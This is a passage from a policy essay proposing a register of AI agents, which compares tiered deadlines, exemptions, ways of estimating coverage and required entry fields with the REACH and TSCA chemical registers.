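As with the first REACH deadline, meeting one trigger is enough to require early registration. A very powerful agent must register early even if it serves few people, and so must an agent that serves millions, even if each of its actions is minor. Unlike the hazard triggers in REACH, none of these tests requires anyone to have already found that the agent is dangerous. The operator knows what it has allowed the agent to do, or can look it up.

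If an operator had not filed the full entry by the deadline for the agent's tier, the provisional listing would lapse and the operator would have to switch the agent off until it filed. This would be useful for forgotten agents, because a company that can't find anyone to complete an agent's entry probably has nobody supervising the agent either.

Switching off an agent that a hospital relies on could do more harm than a late form. An operator should be able to ask for one extension before the deadline, stating which facts are missing and when it will supply them. During the extension, a human would approve every action of the kind that put the agent in its tier. The service would keep running, but the approvals would make delay inconvenient, so most operators would probably rather finish the form.

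Under this scheme, Tallis would still have gained something by launching before Corrow, but its advantage would have lasted four months.

The register should show whether anyone has examined an entry or only received it. An operator whose entry turned out to lack required evidence would return to provisional status and have a few weeks to correct it. Otherwise, operators would again do better by filing a blank answer on time than a good one a day late.

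### Three agents in the tiers

The table places three agents from Norvale in this scheme, with invented numbers of people and actions.

| Agent | What it can do alone | People affected a year | Actions a month | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Place orders of up to €5,000 each, with no daily limit | 60 suppliers | 800 | 1 |
| Recruitment agent, bought from Tallis | Rank applicants and choose whom to invite to interview | 600 applicants | 50 | 1 |
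| Invoice sorter | Put scanned copies of old invoices into folders | None outside Norvale | 20,000 | 3 |

Norvale's purchasing agent is in tier 1. If it can place 40 orders a day at up to €5,000 each, it can spend €200,000 before anyone looks. This might surprise Norvale, which thinks of €5,000 as the agent's limit. Norvale could move the agent to tier 2 by capping its daily spending at €10,000. This would be a good outcome, because the company would have made the agent safer to get a later deadline. If it later raised the cap, it would owe the full entry immediately.

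The recruitment agent affects few people and acts rarely, but it can keep someone from getting a job. It would move to tier 2 if a recruiter approved each decision, including the rejections. That rule would give Norvale an incentive to appoint a recruiter who approves everything without reading it. The authority could ask how often the recruiter overrules the agent. If the recruiter had never done so in 600 cases, that would justify a closer look, though it would not prove that the checking is a sham.

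If the tiers followed the number of actions, the harmless invoice sorter would come first and the recruitment agent last.

### Would operators split their agents?

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. Norvale could replace its purchasing agent with twenty copies, each allowed to spend €10,000 a day, and argue that they all belong in tier 2. This objection is stronger for agents than for chemicals, because copying an agent's configuration takes less work than setting up and running several companies that each import less than 100 tonnes.

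To solve most of this problem, the daily limit should apply to the combined total for everything an operator and its subsidiaries run for the same purpose. Norvale's twenty agents would then count as spending €200,000 a day, and all would be due for registration after four months, though each would still have its own entry. Combining them would sometimes put a harmless deployment in too high a tier, but the only consequence would be an earlier deadline.

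Splitting does not change the result of tests based on what an agent may decide. An agent that chooses whom to interview is in tier 1 whether it handles 600 applicants or six. This is a good reason to base the tiers mainly on permissions and to use quantities only where no other test works.

Agents are harder to classify when they divide a task among themselves. Suppose one agent reads suppliers' bank details, another prepares the payments, and a third releases any payment the second has prepared. The first two may look fairly harmless on their own. Agents that pass work to each other should therefore all be placed in the tier that matches the most they can do together. Operators may not always know which of their agents are connected, but an inspector could start by looking for shared credentials or a shared payment account.

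The same gap can occur without anyone trying to avoid the rules. If Tallis has 400 customers with 600 applicants each a year, its agent affects 240,000 people a year, although no single customer comes near the threshold of 100,000. The twelve dye importers were in the same position. The authority should therefore count the people affected across all deployments of a vendor's product, and require the vendor to file the shared evidence by the earliest deadline.

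None of this would stop an operator that hides agents behind unconnected companies or doesn't list them at all. But such an operator would probably also ignore a register with a single deadline.

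## Setting thresholds and exemptions, and estimating what is missing

An agent can be missing from a register because its operator broke the rules or because the rules did not require it to be registered. The second group may well be larger, and its size depends on the thresholds and exemptions that legislators choose.

Those choices also affect how complete a register looks. Coverage is the share of items within a register's scope that the register lists, so an authority can raise it by narrowing the scope. Suppose a country has 10,000 agents in scope and operators have registered 4,000 of them, so coverage is 40 per cent. The authority then exempts small firms, which run 5,000 of the agents but had registered only 500. Coverage rises to 70 per cent (3,500 out of 5,000), even though the register now lists 500 fewer agents.

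Some exemptions are still necessary. An agent that renames holiday photos, for example, doesn't need an official entry. The chemical laws exempted a great deal, and they differ in how much authorities still learn about what was exempted.

### What the chemical registers leave out

REACH does not require a company to register a substance below one tonne a year. But if the substance counts as hazardous, a separate EU labelling law requires the company to notify ECHA of the hazard, however little it sells. ECHA therefore gets a short entry for some small-volume substances, but none for those whose dangers nobody has studied.

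REACH as passed also exempts polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics and many coatings. According to the law's preamble, the exemption is temporary, lasting until regulators find a practicable and affordable way to identify which polymers need registering. They had not found one by the last registration deadline in 2018. Companies must still register the chemicals that polymers are made from, so the register lists ethylene but not polyethylene. Registers of AI models similarly list models but not the agents built from them.

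For intermediates, the rules depend on containment. An intermediate that never leaves the reaction equipment is outside REACH. One that a company isolates and then stores or ships needs only a reduced dossier, provided the company keeps it under strictly controlled conditions. The company itself judges whether it meets that requirement, and ECHA may or may not check later.

Whether TSCA covers a substance depends mainly on its use. The law's definition of a chemical substance excludes pesticides, drugs, food, cosmetics and medical devices, because other American laws cover them. The same solvent can therefore fall under TSCA when a company sells it for paint and under drug law when it is sold for making tablets, so neither agency has complete information about its use.

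The EPA handles small quantities differently from ECHA. A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year of a new chemical can apply for a low-volume exemption, which the agency has 30 days to refuse. An exempted substance does not join the TSCA Inventory, but the EPA has a file on it. In December 2024 the agency stopped granting these exemptions for PFAS, after having granted hundreds. PFAS are a family of chemicals that break down so slowly that small quantities are a poor reason to exempt them.

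Nobody knows how many unregistered substances are on the European market. By 2018 companies had registered only about a fifth as many substances as the EU's old list contained. Some of the others are no longer made, some are made or imported in quantities too small to require registration, and some may be sold illegally. The register doesn't show how many fall into each group. National inspectors, who coordinate their campaigns through a forum at ECHA, have caught companies selling substances they should have registered. But inspectors often visit companies they already suspect, so the share of offenders they find may be well above the share in the whole market. It could also be lower if the worst offenders are importers unknown to inspectors.

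### Which agents the EU database covers

The AI Act also sets its boundary by use. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk, among them education, employment, credit, policing and border control. Under Article 49, a provider must register itself and any system intended for one of the listed uses before putting the system on the market. The current legal text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 71*, makes most entries in the database public and machine-readable. Entries for policing and migration go into a section that only authorities can read, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. The database does not cover high-risk AI in medical devices and other regulated products.

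Among the organisations that use these systems, only public bodies have to register. Norvale has three agents, but its name would not appear in the database. The purchasing agent and the invoice sorter do not fall under any Annex III use. The recruitment agent does, but Tallis would file that entry (unless Article 111 exempts it), and the entry would look the same whether Tallis had one customer or 400. A city council that used the same agent would have to register its use.

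Under the law, the database would give a fairly good view of products on sale for certain sensitive uses, and of public bodies that use them. It would not give the "comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" described on its test page, the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*.

Two other duties would fill some of the gap, and both appear in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act. Before first using a high-risk system, banks that score people's credit, insurers that price life and health cover, and private companies that provide public services must assess how it affects fundamental rights and notify an authority of the results. The authority will learn of some private users that the database omits. Any organisation that uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions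 about people must also tell those people. An applicant who hears that an agent ranked her could look for it in the database and report it if it's missing.

### The exemption that providers grant themselves

Even within the Annex III areas, a provider can conclude that its own system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this when the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions:

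- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, for example by automatically evaluating their likely performance at work, is always high-risk.

Suppose Tallis sells a second agent that renames application files and forwards them to the right department. This is a narrow procedural task, so hardly anyone would object to exempting it. The ranking agent could not qualify, because it profiles applicants. A third agent, which summarises each application for a recruiter, is much harder to classify. Tallis could call the summaries preparatory work, but a recruiter with 600 applications may read nothing else, in which case a bad summary amounts to a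 rejection. Tallis first decides for itself whether the agent is exempt, and can start selling it without an authority's agreement.

The provider must still document its assessment and register the exempted system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. Industry largely welcomed this, while civil society groups and some legislators warned that it could become an enforcement loophole, according to *A view from Brussels*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Parliament and the Council rejected the proposal, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* also describes this as a reversal of earlier drafts. The final law keeps the requirement because registering these systems "remains crucial for effective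 market surveillance and public accountability", according to Recital 22 (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*).

The European Union's amending regulation shortens the form that a provider must complete for an exempted system. It deletes two items from Section B of Annex VIII, the short summary of the grounds for the exemption (point 7) and the list of member states where the system is on the market or in use (point 9). The provider must still give its name, the system's name and purpose, the condition it relies on for the exemption, and whether the system is still on the market.

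Losing point 7 matters even though the field is short. A journalist could see that Tallis claims its summarising agent does "preparatory work" but not why Tallis thinks so. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but they need a reason to pick that entry out of perhaps thousands. Without point 9, an Irish inspector cannot easily find the exempted systems on sale in Ireland. Dropping point 7 also seems to save providers little work, because they have to write the full assessment anyway and could summarise it in a paragraph.

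The result is still better than a silent exemption, as a comparison with the chemical rules makes clear.

| Rule | What it leaves out | What the authority still learns |
|---|---|---|
| REACH, one tonne a year | Small quantities of any substance | A short notice if the substance counts as hazardous; otherwise nothing |
| REACH, polymers | Plastics and similar materials | The building blocks |
| TSCA, low volume | New chemicals up to 10,000 kg a year | A notice, which the EPA can refuse within 30 days |
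| AI Act, Annex III | Agents for any use not on the list | Nothing through the database |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Systems for listed uses that the provider considers low-risk | A short public entry, and the full assessment on request |

For a register of agents, the low-volume exemption is probably the best model. An operator that wants to leave an agent out would file one line giving the reason, and the authority would have 30 days to object. If it did not, the exemption would last as long as the reason remained true. Operators would not need to file anything for agents with no access to money, other people's records or anything outside the operator's own systems, as long as the authority checked a sample of operators now and then. Whatever exemptions it allows, the authority should publish the number of exempted agents next to the coverage figure, so that readers don't mistake a narrower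 scope for a more complete register.

### When the EU duty to register begins

The database is not open yet. Henning (2026) wrote in July 2026, in the Euractiv news report *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, that the Commission would establish it only in the second half of 2027. *The View from Brussels # 27-2026* (2026), a newsletter from the German internet industry association eco, relays the Euractiv report and gives the date as the third quarter of 2027.

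The duty to register may already have started. The amending regulation postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's third chapter, which classify high-risk systems and set most of the duties of providers and users. It did not postpone Article 49, the registration duty in Section 5, so that article kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Henning points out that companies might still have had to register by then, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records that the requirement "formally remains applicable" from that date. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, doesn't settle the matter, because none of its seven milestones is a starting date for registration.

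A good argument on the other side is that Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 and does not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act has a duty to register high-risk systems but no working rule for identifying them. The Act's fines for providers mostly refer to Article 16, which is in Section 3 and includes registration among a provider's duties. Some developers are a little more exposed because the Commission's AI Office supervises them directly and can fine them for breaking any applicable provision. This applies, for example, to a company that builds a hiring agent on its own general-purpose model.

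The most sensible reading is probably that the duty has existed on paper since August 2026, but that no company can fulfil it until the database opens and few risk a fine before December 2027. The Commission could settle the question with a short notice. If the database opens in the third quarter of 2027, providers will have two to five months to file before the high-risk rules start, compared with the six months REACH allowed for pre-registration.

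### Agents that their own organisation doesn't know about

A scope rule can't help with an agent that nobody in the organisation knows about. Elsayed and Jones's ten interviews cannot show how common such agents are. Many of the percentages in circulation come from companies that sell software for finding agents and so benefit when the number is high.

An independent survey of managers would also miss some agents, because managers cannot report agents they have never heard of. Suppose 30 per cent (an invented figure) of security chiefs said they had found an unapproved agent in the past year. The other 70 per cent would include some whose companies had no such agents and some whose companies had never looked, and the companies that had never looked might have the most unapproved agents.

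An anonymous survey of staff should give a closer estimate. The question would need to be concrete, since people disagree about what an agent is. An example is "In the past month, have you used software that took actions through a work account without approval of each step?" Readers also need to know who received the survey, how many replied, how the question was worded and who paid for it, because a percentage alone is a weak basis for deciding how many inspectors to hire.

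A search is better still. Norvale could choose five of its twenty departments at random and check their credentials, network traffic and expense claims. Expense claims are easy to forget, but somebody has usually paid for a subscription. If the search found six unlisted agents, the company might have about 24 unlisted agents in all. Five departments is a small sample, so the true number could easily be 10 or 50, but the estimate would at least be based on what was found.

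### Estimating coverage from two lists

A national authority cannot search every company, but it can estimate what its register is missing by comparing it with a second list. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If 60 per cent of a later catch have marks, they conclude that they marked about 60 per cent of the fish in the lake.

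Suppose operators have registered 8,000 agents. The authority then obtains network logs from a few internet companies and identifies 2,000 different agents in them, 1,200 of which are registered.

- Estimated coverage is 1,200 ÷ 2,000, or 60 per cent.
- The estimated total is 8,000 ÷ 0.6, or about 13,300 agents.
- About 5,300 agents are therefore missing from the register. The logs caught 800 of them, and roughly 4,500 appear on neither list.

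If the 2,000 agents were a random sample and chance were the only source of error, coverage would be between 58 and 62 per cent, and the total between about 12,900 and 13,800. These ranges are misleadingly narrow because the assumptions introduce larger errors.

The most important assumption is that registered agents are no more likely to appear in the logs than unregistered ones. This will often be false. A careful company that gives its agent its own credentials and runs it on the office network makes the agent easy to see, and probably registers it too. An agent running on a laptop with a borrowed password is hard to see and unlikely to be registered. The next table uses invented numbers for these two groups, which add up to the same totals as before.

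| Agents | Actually running | Registered | Seen in the logs | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On office networks, with their own credentials | 8,000 | 5,600 | 1,600 | 1,120 |
| On laptops, with borrowed credentials | 12,000 | 2,400 | 400 | 80 |
| Total | 20,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 |

The authority would see only the totals for registered agents, logged agents and agents on both lists, so it would again calculate 60 per cent coverage. True coverage is 40 per cent, because 20,000 agents are running. The estimate is too high because office agents are heavily overrepresented in the logs and are also the most likely to be registered.

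If the authority can tell the two groups apart, it can correct the error by estimating the size of each separately. Among the office agents in the logs, 1,120 of 1,600 are registered, or 70 per cent. Among the laptop agents, 80 of 400 are registered, or 20 per cent. Dividing the number of registered agents in each group by these shares gives 8,000 and 12,000, the correct totals. In practice the groups will be less distinct, so separating them will remove only part of the error. An agent that runs on private hardware and never touches a monitored network cannot appear in the logs, so no calculation based on them can account for it. The authority should therefore usually treat its coverage figure as a maximum and its total as a minimum.

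Poor matching has the opposite effect and makes the estimated total too high. If 200 of the 800 apparently unregistered agents were on the register under other names, coverage would be 70 per cent and the total about 11,400. The two lists must also count the same thing. Logs record instances, so the authority has to group them into deployments before comparing them with a register of deployments. The lists should also cover the same week, or agents that operators switched off in between will look as if they never registered.

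The choice of second list matters as much as the calculation. The worst choice would be another list that operators join voluntarily, such as a directory of agent cards, because the same conscientious operators would be on both. The best would be a thorough search of a few hundred randomly chosen organisations, including small ones. This would cost more than using a set of logs, but the chance of finding an agent would depend less on how visible its operator has made it.

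### Making registration hard to avoid

Estimating the number of missing agents is easier than getting them registered. An authority can fine operators that don't file, but it has to find them first. REACH relies partly on customers to notice unregistered suppliers. A supplier puts its registration number on the safety data sheet that goes out with a hazardous substance. If the number is missing, it is in the buyer's interest to ask why, because an unregistered supplier may have to stop deliveries.

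Agents also depend on other companies' services, and some of those companies could ask for an agent's register number before dealing with it. Warner's bill takes this approach for large platforms, and Estonian banks could do the same with agent codes.

| Where the check happens | Agents it would reach | How an agent could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and payment companies | Those that spend money | By using a person's card or login |
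| Identity services, such as a company's staff directory | Those with their own credentials | By borrowing an employee's password |
| Cloud services and suppliers of AI models | Most agents, including those that never spend money | By running a downloaded model on private hardware |

Banks are well placed to refuse an agent without a number. There are few of them, they already check customers, and a refusal stops only one payment, which a human can then approve. Norvale's purchasing agent would need a number within days, but a check at banks would miss the recruitment agent, which never pays anyone. Identity services would reach both agents as long as Norvale gives them their own credentials. A strict rule might discourage operators from doing so, because they could avoid the check by going back to shared passwords, which would make the agents harder to trace than before.

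The supplier of a model sees nearly everything an agent does with it, including the laptop agent's requests. But it often cannot tell whether requests come from an agent or a chatbot, and one access key may serve fifty deployments. A mistaken refusal would also stop the whole agent at once, which could be serious in a hospital. Suppliers are therefore better placed to ask for a register number than to cut off service. They could require customers to state whether a key serves an agent and, if so, to give the agent's register number. They could then report to the authority how many customers left the number blank.

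All these checks would need the secure proof of identity that Ansper found missing from Estonia's plan. They would also give a few large companies a say in whose agents can work, so the authority should set the conditions and provide a quick appeal. Registering would also have to be free and nearly instant, or a small firm would have a good excuse to skip it and use the owner's card.

Once a service checks registration effectively, its records are no longer useful for estimating coverage. If banks refuse every unregistered agent they recognise, all the agents identified in their payment records will be registered, and comparing those records with the register will give a coverage of 100 per cent. Unregistered agents will still be operating, but the banks will not recognise them because they pay with a person's card. An authority that makes payment conditional on registration should therefore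 base its estimate on random searches.

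## Deciding what information each entry must carry

A register of every agent in the country would be of little use if it contained only names. In 1982, anyone could look up in the TSCA Inventory whether a solvent counted as an existing chemical, but not whether it damaged the liver.

Congress had asked only for a plain list. GAO explains that a separate power in TSCA's reporting section let the EPA ask companies about uses, quantities, exposed workers and any health data they had, and that the agency used this power for chemicals that might be a concern. Leaving hazard data off the list probably seemed safe, because section 4 of the act let the EPA require tests where data were missing.

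### Evidence before tests

Section 4 proved very hard to use because the findings it required were circular. Suppose that in 1985 the EPA suspected a listed solvent of damaging nerves and wanted its makers to test it. The agency first needed some evidence of harm to show that the solvent might present an unreasonable risk, and that evidence would normally have come from the test.

The EPA could argue from quantity and exposure instead. That required evidence of exposure rather than harm, but the EPA had little of either. Either way, the agency had to write a regulation for the chemical, justify each test, and be ready to defend the result in court.

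*Toxic Ignorance* (Roe, Pease and colleagues, 1997), a report for the Environmental Defense Fund, calls this a Catch-22, because the agency had to "already have data in order to show that it needs data". *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished* (Marrapese, Watson and Amick, 2026) is much more favorable to the current act, but it agrees about the old version and adds that the regulations often took years. By 2005 the EPA had used section 4 to require tests of fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005). It had also negotiated tests of about 60 chemicals, which was quicker but required companies to agree.

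The act even gave companies a reason not to test their chemicals, because they had to immediately report any substantial risk they discovered. GAO adds that companies generally did not have to submit results showing that a chemical was safe. An untested chemical could therefore look better to an official reading the files than a well-tested one.

### How much was missing

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, began measuring the gap in 1980. It combined the TSCA Inventory with lists of pesticides, drugs, cosmetics and food additives, and drew a random sample of 675 from the 65,725 entries. It checked these for a minimum of toxicity information, then chose 100 substances that had the minimum and examined their tests in detail. The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, published in 1984, reports that 40 of the 100 were ordinary industrial chemicals. None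 of the 40 had enough data for a complete assessment of the danger to health, even though the council had already excluded the least-studied substances. Roe and colleagues, drawing on the study's tables, report that 78 per cent of chemicals made in quantities above a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year lacked even the minimum.

Manufacturers certainly held some studies that the council never saw. The council's committee argued in the National Academies' *Data Evaluation* that if no outsider can review data, the data effectively do not exist.

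For *Toxic Ignorance*, Roe and colleagues randomly sampled 100 chemicals that regulators were already watching and that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. They found that 71 lacked a complete set of public results from the basic health tests that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had agreed on in 1990. The share was probably higher among all high-volume chemicals, since regulators tend to watch chemicals that somebody has tested. Dow and DuPont checked the findings for 17 of their own chemicals and agreed with 15. One disagreement was over private studies and the other was over a published study that the researchers had missed. That is a small sample, but both companies had good reason to look for mistakes.

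In 1998 the EPA searched for public data on all 2,863 high-volume chemicals under six headings, such as short-term poisoning, birth defects and harm to wildlife. Only 7 per cent of the chemicals had data under all six, 50 per cent had data under one to five, and 43 per cent had none. The 7 per cent is compatible with the higher figure of 29 per cent with complete data in *Toxic Ignorance*, because the EPA also required environmental data and its list included chemicals that no regulator had been watching.

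### Asking companies to volunteer

Later in 1998 the EPA launched the voluntary High Production Volume Challenge, which invited companies to "sponsor" about 2,800 chemicals by summarising existing studies, filling any gaps in the basic data and making everything public. By July 2004 companies had sponsored more than 2,200, according to EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*. Of the some 11,600 studies they summarised, about 6,800 had never been public. Part of the data gap therefore existed because companies hadn't disclosed studies they already had, which they could fix cheaply once the EPA asked.

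The programme was worse at producing new data. Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10 per cent of the data points, and otherwise relied on old studies and on inference from similar chemicals. *High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison, 2007) reports that the EPA or Denison's own organisation, the Environmental Defense Fund, had real concerns about a large majority of the first submissions, though revisions seem to have resolved many of them. Two and a half years after the deadline for final data sets, only 40 per cent of the chemicals had one. Denison gave the industry a D and the EPA a C-minus. His organisation had helped launch the programme, so he was not looking for it to fail, and he also credits it with covering more chemicals in less time than anything the EPA had tried before. The agency published its first hazard assessments from the data, covering 101 chemicals, in September 2007 (*EPA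 issues list of high volume chemicals*, 2007).

If no company sponsored a chemical, the EPA still had to require tests to get data on it. There were 265 of these "orphans" in 2007, and the EPA had managed to require tests of 16.

Congress removed most of the circular requirement in 2016. The EPA can now order tests it needs to evaluate a chemical's risk without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous, though it must explain why it needs them. But as of mid-2026 it had not issued a test order since October 2024, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The law firm thinks more are unlikely until the agency has reviewed existing studies, which companies now have until May 2027 to submit. Reading the old studies before ordering new tests makes sense, especially when the tests would use animals. But officials must still decide to order tests for each chemical,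 and any delay in collecting old studies also delays new ones.

### REACH's fixed lists

The annexes to REACH list the data that every dossier must contain, so nobody has to decide that a particular chemical needs testing. The list grows with the tonnage each company makes or imports. The table gives some examples.

| Tonnes a year | Data added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Skin irritation and allergy, mutations in bacteria, poisoning by a single dose, harm to water fleas and algae |
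| 10 or more | A 28-day study of repeated doses, a first screening for effects on reproduction, harm to fish |
| 100 or more | A 90-day study, effects on the unborn young of one animal species, long-term harm to aquatic life |
| 1,000 or more | Effects on the unborn young of a second species, a longer study of reproduction, sometimes a cancer study |

A company must submit a proposal and wait for ECHA's approval before running the expensive animal studies required at the two upper levels. The lowest level keeps a little of TSCA's circularity, because an existing substance below 10 tonnes needs only physical and chemical data unless its structure or uses suggest a hazard. But a predicted hazard is enough to trigger the full list of required data, and the company has to make that prediction.

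A company can leave out a test if it gives an accepted reason, such as that an inorganic salt can't biodegrade. It can also use "read-across", which means inferring a result from tests of a similar substance. Both options save money and spare animals, but they are easy to apply too broadly. When Springer and colleagues screened high-tonnage dossiers, the cases they had to leave for further analysis mostly contained data on another substance or a justification for having no data. Similarity also predicts some effects far better than others. Roe and colleagues cite a joint American and European study in which predictions from chemical structure matched test results fairly well for at least one health effect and very poorly for others.

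A REACH dossier at least shows which test is missing and why the company omitted it, so a reader can disagree with the reason. The TSCA Inventory did not show when a test was missing.

### What developers disclose about agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent for agents to the 1998 review. It records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used products as of 31 December 2025, drawn from public documents and correspondence with developers. Eight of the 45 facts concern safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 products.

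| What the researchers looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| A safety document about the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Acts on its own, with no documented way to stop it | 4 |

In one of the paper's case studies, the count of agents with their own safety document is two, not four. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about their safety.

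As with the chemicals, developers may have run tests for the blank entries without publishing the results. Judging by the Challenge, requiring them to file what they have would fill many of the 135 gaps. The researchers asked every company to correct its answers but could not require it, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments in the four weeks allowed. The sample leans towards large and prominent developers, so smaller vendors may well disclose less.

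For platforms on which businesses build their own agents, 66 per cent of the safety answers were blank, compared with 44 per cent for chat products. Norvale would probably use such a platform, and it could not fill all the gaps by itself. As Staufer and colleagues point out, the platform provider cannot foresee how each customer will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the model. An entry for a deployment therefore needs facts from both the provider and the customer.

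Many developers offer tests of the underlying model in place of tests of the agent, which is a form of read-across. It may be reasonable for some questions, such as whether the model produces insulting emails. But the model's developer has never seen Norvale's ordering system, so its tests are no evidence that the purchasing agent will keep to its spending limit. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators who rely on documents about the model may feel safer than they should.

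### A minimum entry for an agent

A full entry needs a little more information than the provisional listing proposed for existing agents. The table shows a full entry for Norvale's purchasing agent, with invented details.

| Field | Norvale's entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and launch date | Norvale; 4 February | Human for the operator, software for the date |
| Model and version | A general-purpose model rented from its developer, with the exact version; last changed in June | Software |
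| Purpose | Buying parts for the factory from suppliers; no hiring of contractors | Human |
| Tools and permissions | Reads stock records, sends and reads email, creates orders, reads the staff directory | Software for the list, human for why the agent needs each item |
| Spending and action limits | €5,000 per order, which the ordering system enforces; no daily limit; a human buyer approves larger orders | Software for limits that a system enforces, human for the rest |
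| Oversight contact | The head of purchasing, with a deputy for nights and weekends | Human |
| Means of suspension | The head of security revokes the agent's credentials, which takes two minutes; last tried in May; orders already sent still stand | Human, with the date of the last trial from software |
| Test results | Outside security test in March, including hidden instructions in web pages; not repeated since the model changed | Software for dates and versions, human for what the test covered |
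| Incidents | One in the past year, in about 9,600 actions: a €4,800 order for hinges from a supplier that did not exist | Software for the number of actions, human for the description |

Filling in this entry would show Norvale that the agent can read the staff directory, which it doesn't need for buying hinges. It probably got this access from whoever set it up, since Elsayed and Jones found that agents in companies usually run with their creator's permissions. The specialists they interviewed wanted each agent's record to include evidence that the agent has only the access it needs. The permissions field therefore has one part for what the agent can reach, which software can list, and another for why it needs that access, which only a person can explain. If nobody can explain a permission, Norvale should remove it.

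The limits field has to include how each limit is enforced. If Norvale had only written "never spend more than €5,000" into the agent's instructions, a hidden instruction on a supplier's web page might lead the agent to ignore it. A cap in the ordering system would still apply.

Suspending an agent requires more information than a name and a telephone number. On some of the platforms in the Index, a customer's only options are to stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment. If that were true of Norvale's platform, stopping a runaway purchasing agent might also cut off the agent that answers customer complaints. The head of security should know this before an emergency, which is also why the trial run in May matters.

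A register should not accept blank fields. Staufer and colleagues use separate labels for information they could not find, things they confirmed did not exist, and questions that did not apply. A register could do the same with "not tested", "not known" and "not applicable, because …". Otherwise an untested agent would appear to have no problems, as untested chemicals did in the EPA's files. Incident counts have a similar weakness, because an operator that keeps no logs can honestly report no incidents. The entry should therefore include the number of actions that the logs cover, since one incident in 9,600 logged actions is more reassuring than none in an unknown number.

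### Evidence that grows with the agent's powers

REACH's lists suggest how much test evidence to require. For agents, the amount would depend on the three tiers already used for the deadlines.

- In tier 3, the operator files whatever test results it has, and "not tested" is acceptable.
- In tier 2, the operator files the vendor's tests of the product and its own check that the limits hold.
- In tier 1, the operator files a test of the deployment as it actually runs, including attempts to trick it with hidden instructions.

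The operator must provide this evidence because of the agent's permissions and reach, so the authority never has to show that a particular agent might be dangerous. Because the purchasing agent is in tier 1 and its March test covered the old model, Norvale would have to repeat the test or explain why the result still applies.

Waivers would work as they do for chemicals. For example, an agent that reads nothing from outside the company could skip the test with hidden instructions if the operator gave that as the reason. Read-across, or using one deployment's test results for another, should be allowed only when the tested parts match, so a test of the model alone would not count as evidence about limits or permissions.

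### Would a long form keep people away?

Operators faced with nine fields and a security test might decide not to register. The chemical record gives this objection some support. By 2005, companies had withdrawn more than 1,600 of the 32,000 notices they had filed for new chemicals. EPA officials told GAO that companies often gave up on a chemical with an uncertain market when the agency asked for test data, because they might not earn back the cost of testing. Withdrawing a notice kept the chemical off the market, but an operator that gives up on the form can keep running its agent, so a demanding register could miss the agents it most needs to record.

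The TSCA Inventory, by contrast, used a very short form and received tens of thousands of entries. Nearly twenty years after its first edition, the EPA could find no basic public data for 43 per cent of the high-volume chemicals. Adding the data afterwards was slow because companies already had the listing they wanted. A register of agents would probably have the same problem if it began by collecting only names and left questions about testing for later.

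The objection is right that work matters, but the work depends more on how the fields are filled in than on how many there are. A field that software fills in takes the operator almost no work, and Elsayed and Jones propose that companies generate such records automatically from the platforms their agents run on. If a company has 300 deployments and the human statements take half an hour per entry, it spends 150 hours on them. If somebody has to look up every permission and version by hand and each entry takes ten hours, it spends 3,000. The authority should therefore test the form on real operators and cut any human statement that nobody would use.

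Software can't fill in much of the entry for an agent on an employee's laptop, because there may be no platform to read from. The agent's owner, who is already among the least likely to register, would have to fill in everything by hand. A short entry is better than none, so the authority could accept a provisional listing for longer if the agent cannot spend money or change other people's records. Testing is also expensive, and for a small firm it could cost more than the agent saves. The firm could lower the agent's limits until it falls into a tier that requires less.

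The authority will still leave something out of the first version of the form, so it should have the power to ask any operator for more facts or tests when it needs them, without first having to show that the agent may be dangerous.

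## Checking whether entries are true and complete

ECHA accepts nearly every REACH dossier it receives. In 2025 it issued 13,600 decisions accepting new or updated dossiers and 151 rejecting them, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some of the rejections were for unpaid fees. But when ECHA's scientists read individual dossiers closely, they usually find that required data are missing. An agent register could have the same problem, because an operator can fill in all nine fields and still leave out important information.

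### How an incomplete dossier gets a number

Every dossier first gets a completeness check. Software confirms that the required fields are filled in, and staff also look at some dossiers (31 per cent in 2025). If staff find a gap, they ask the company for an update, as they did 639 times that year. Nobody at this stage judges whether a study is sound or whether a reason for omitting one is valid. A dossier that passes gets its registration number.

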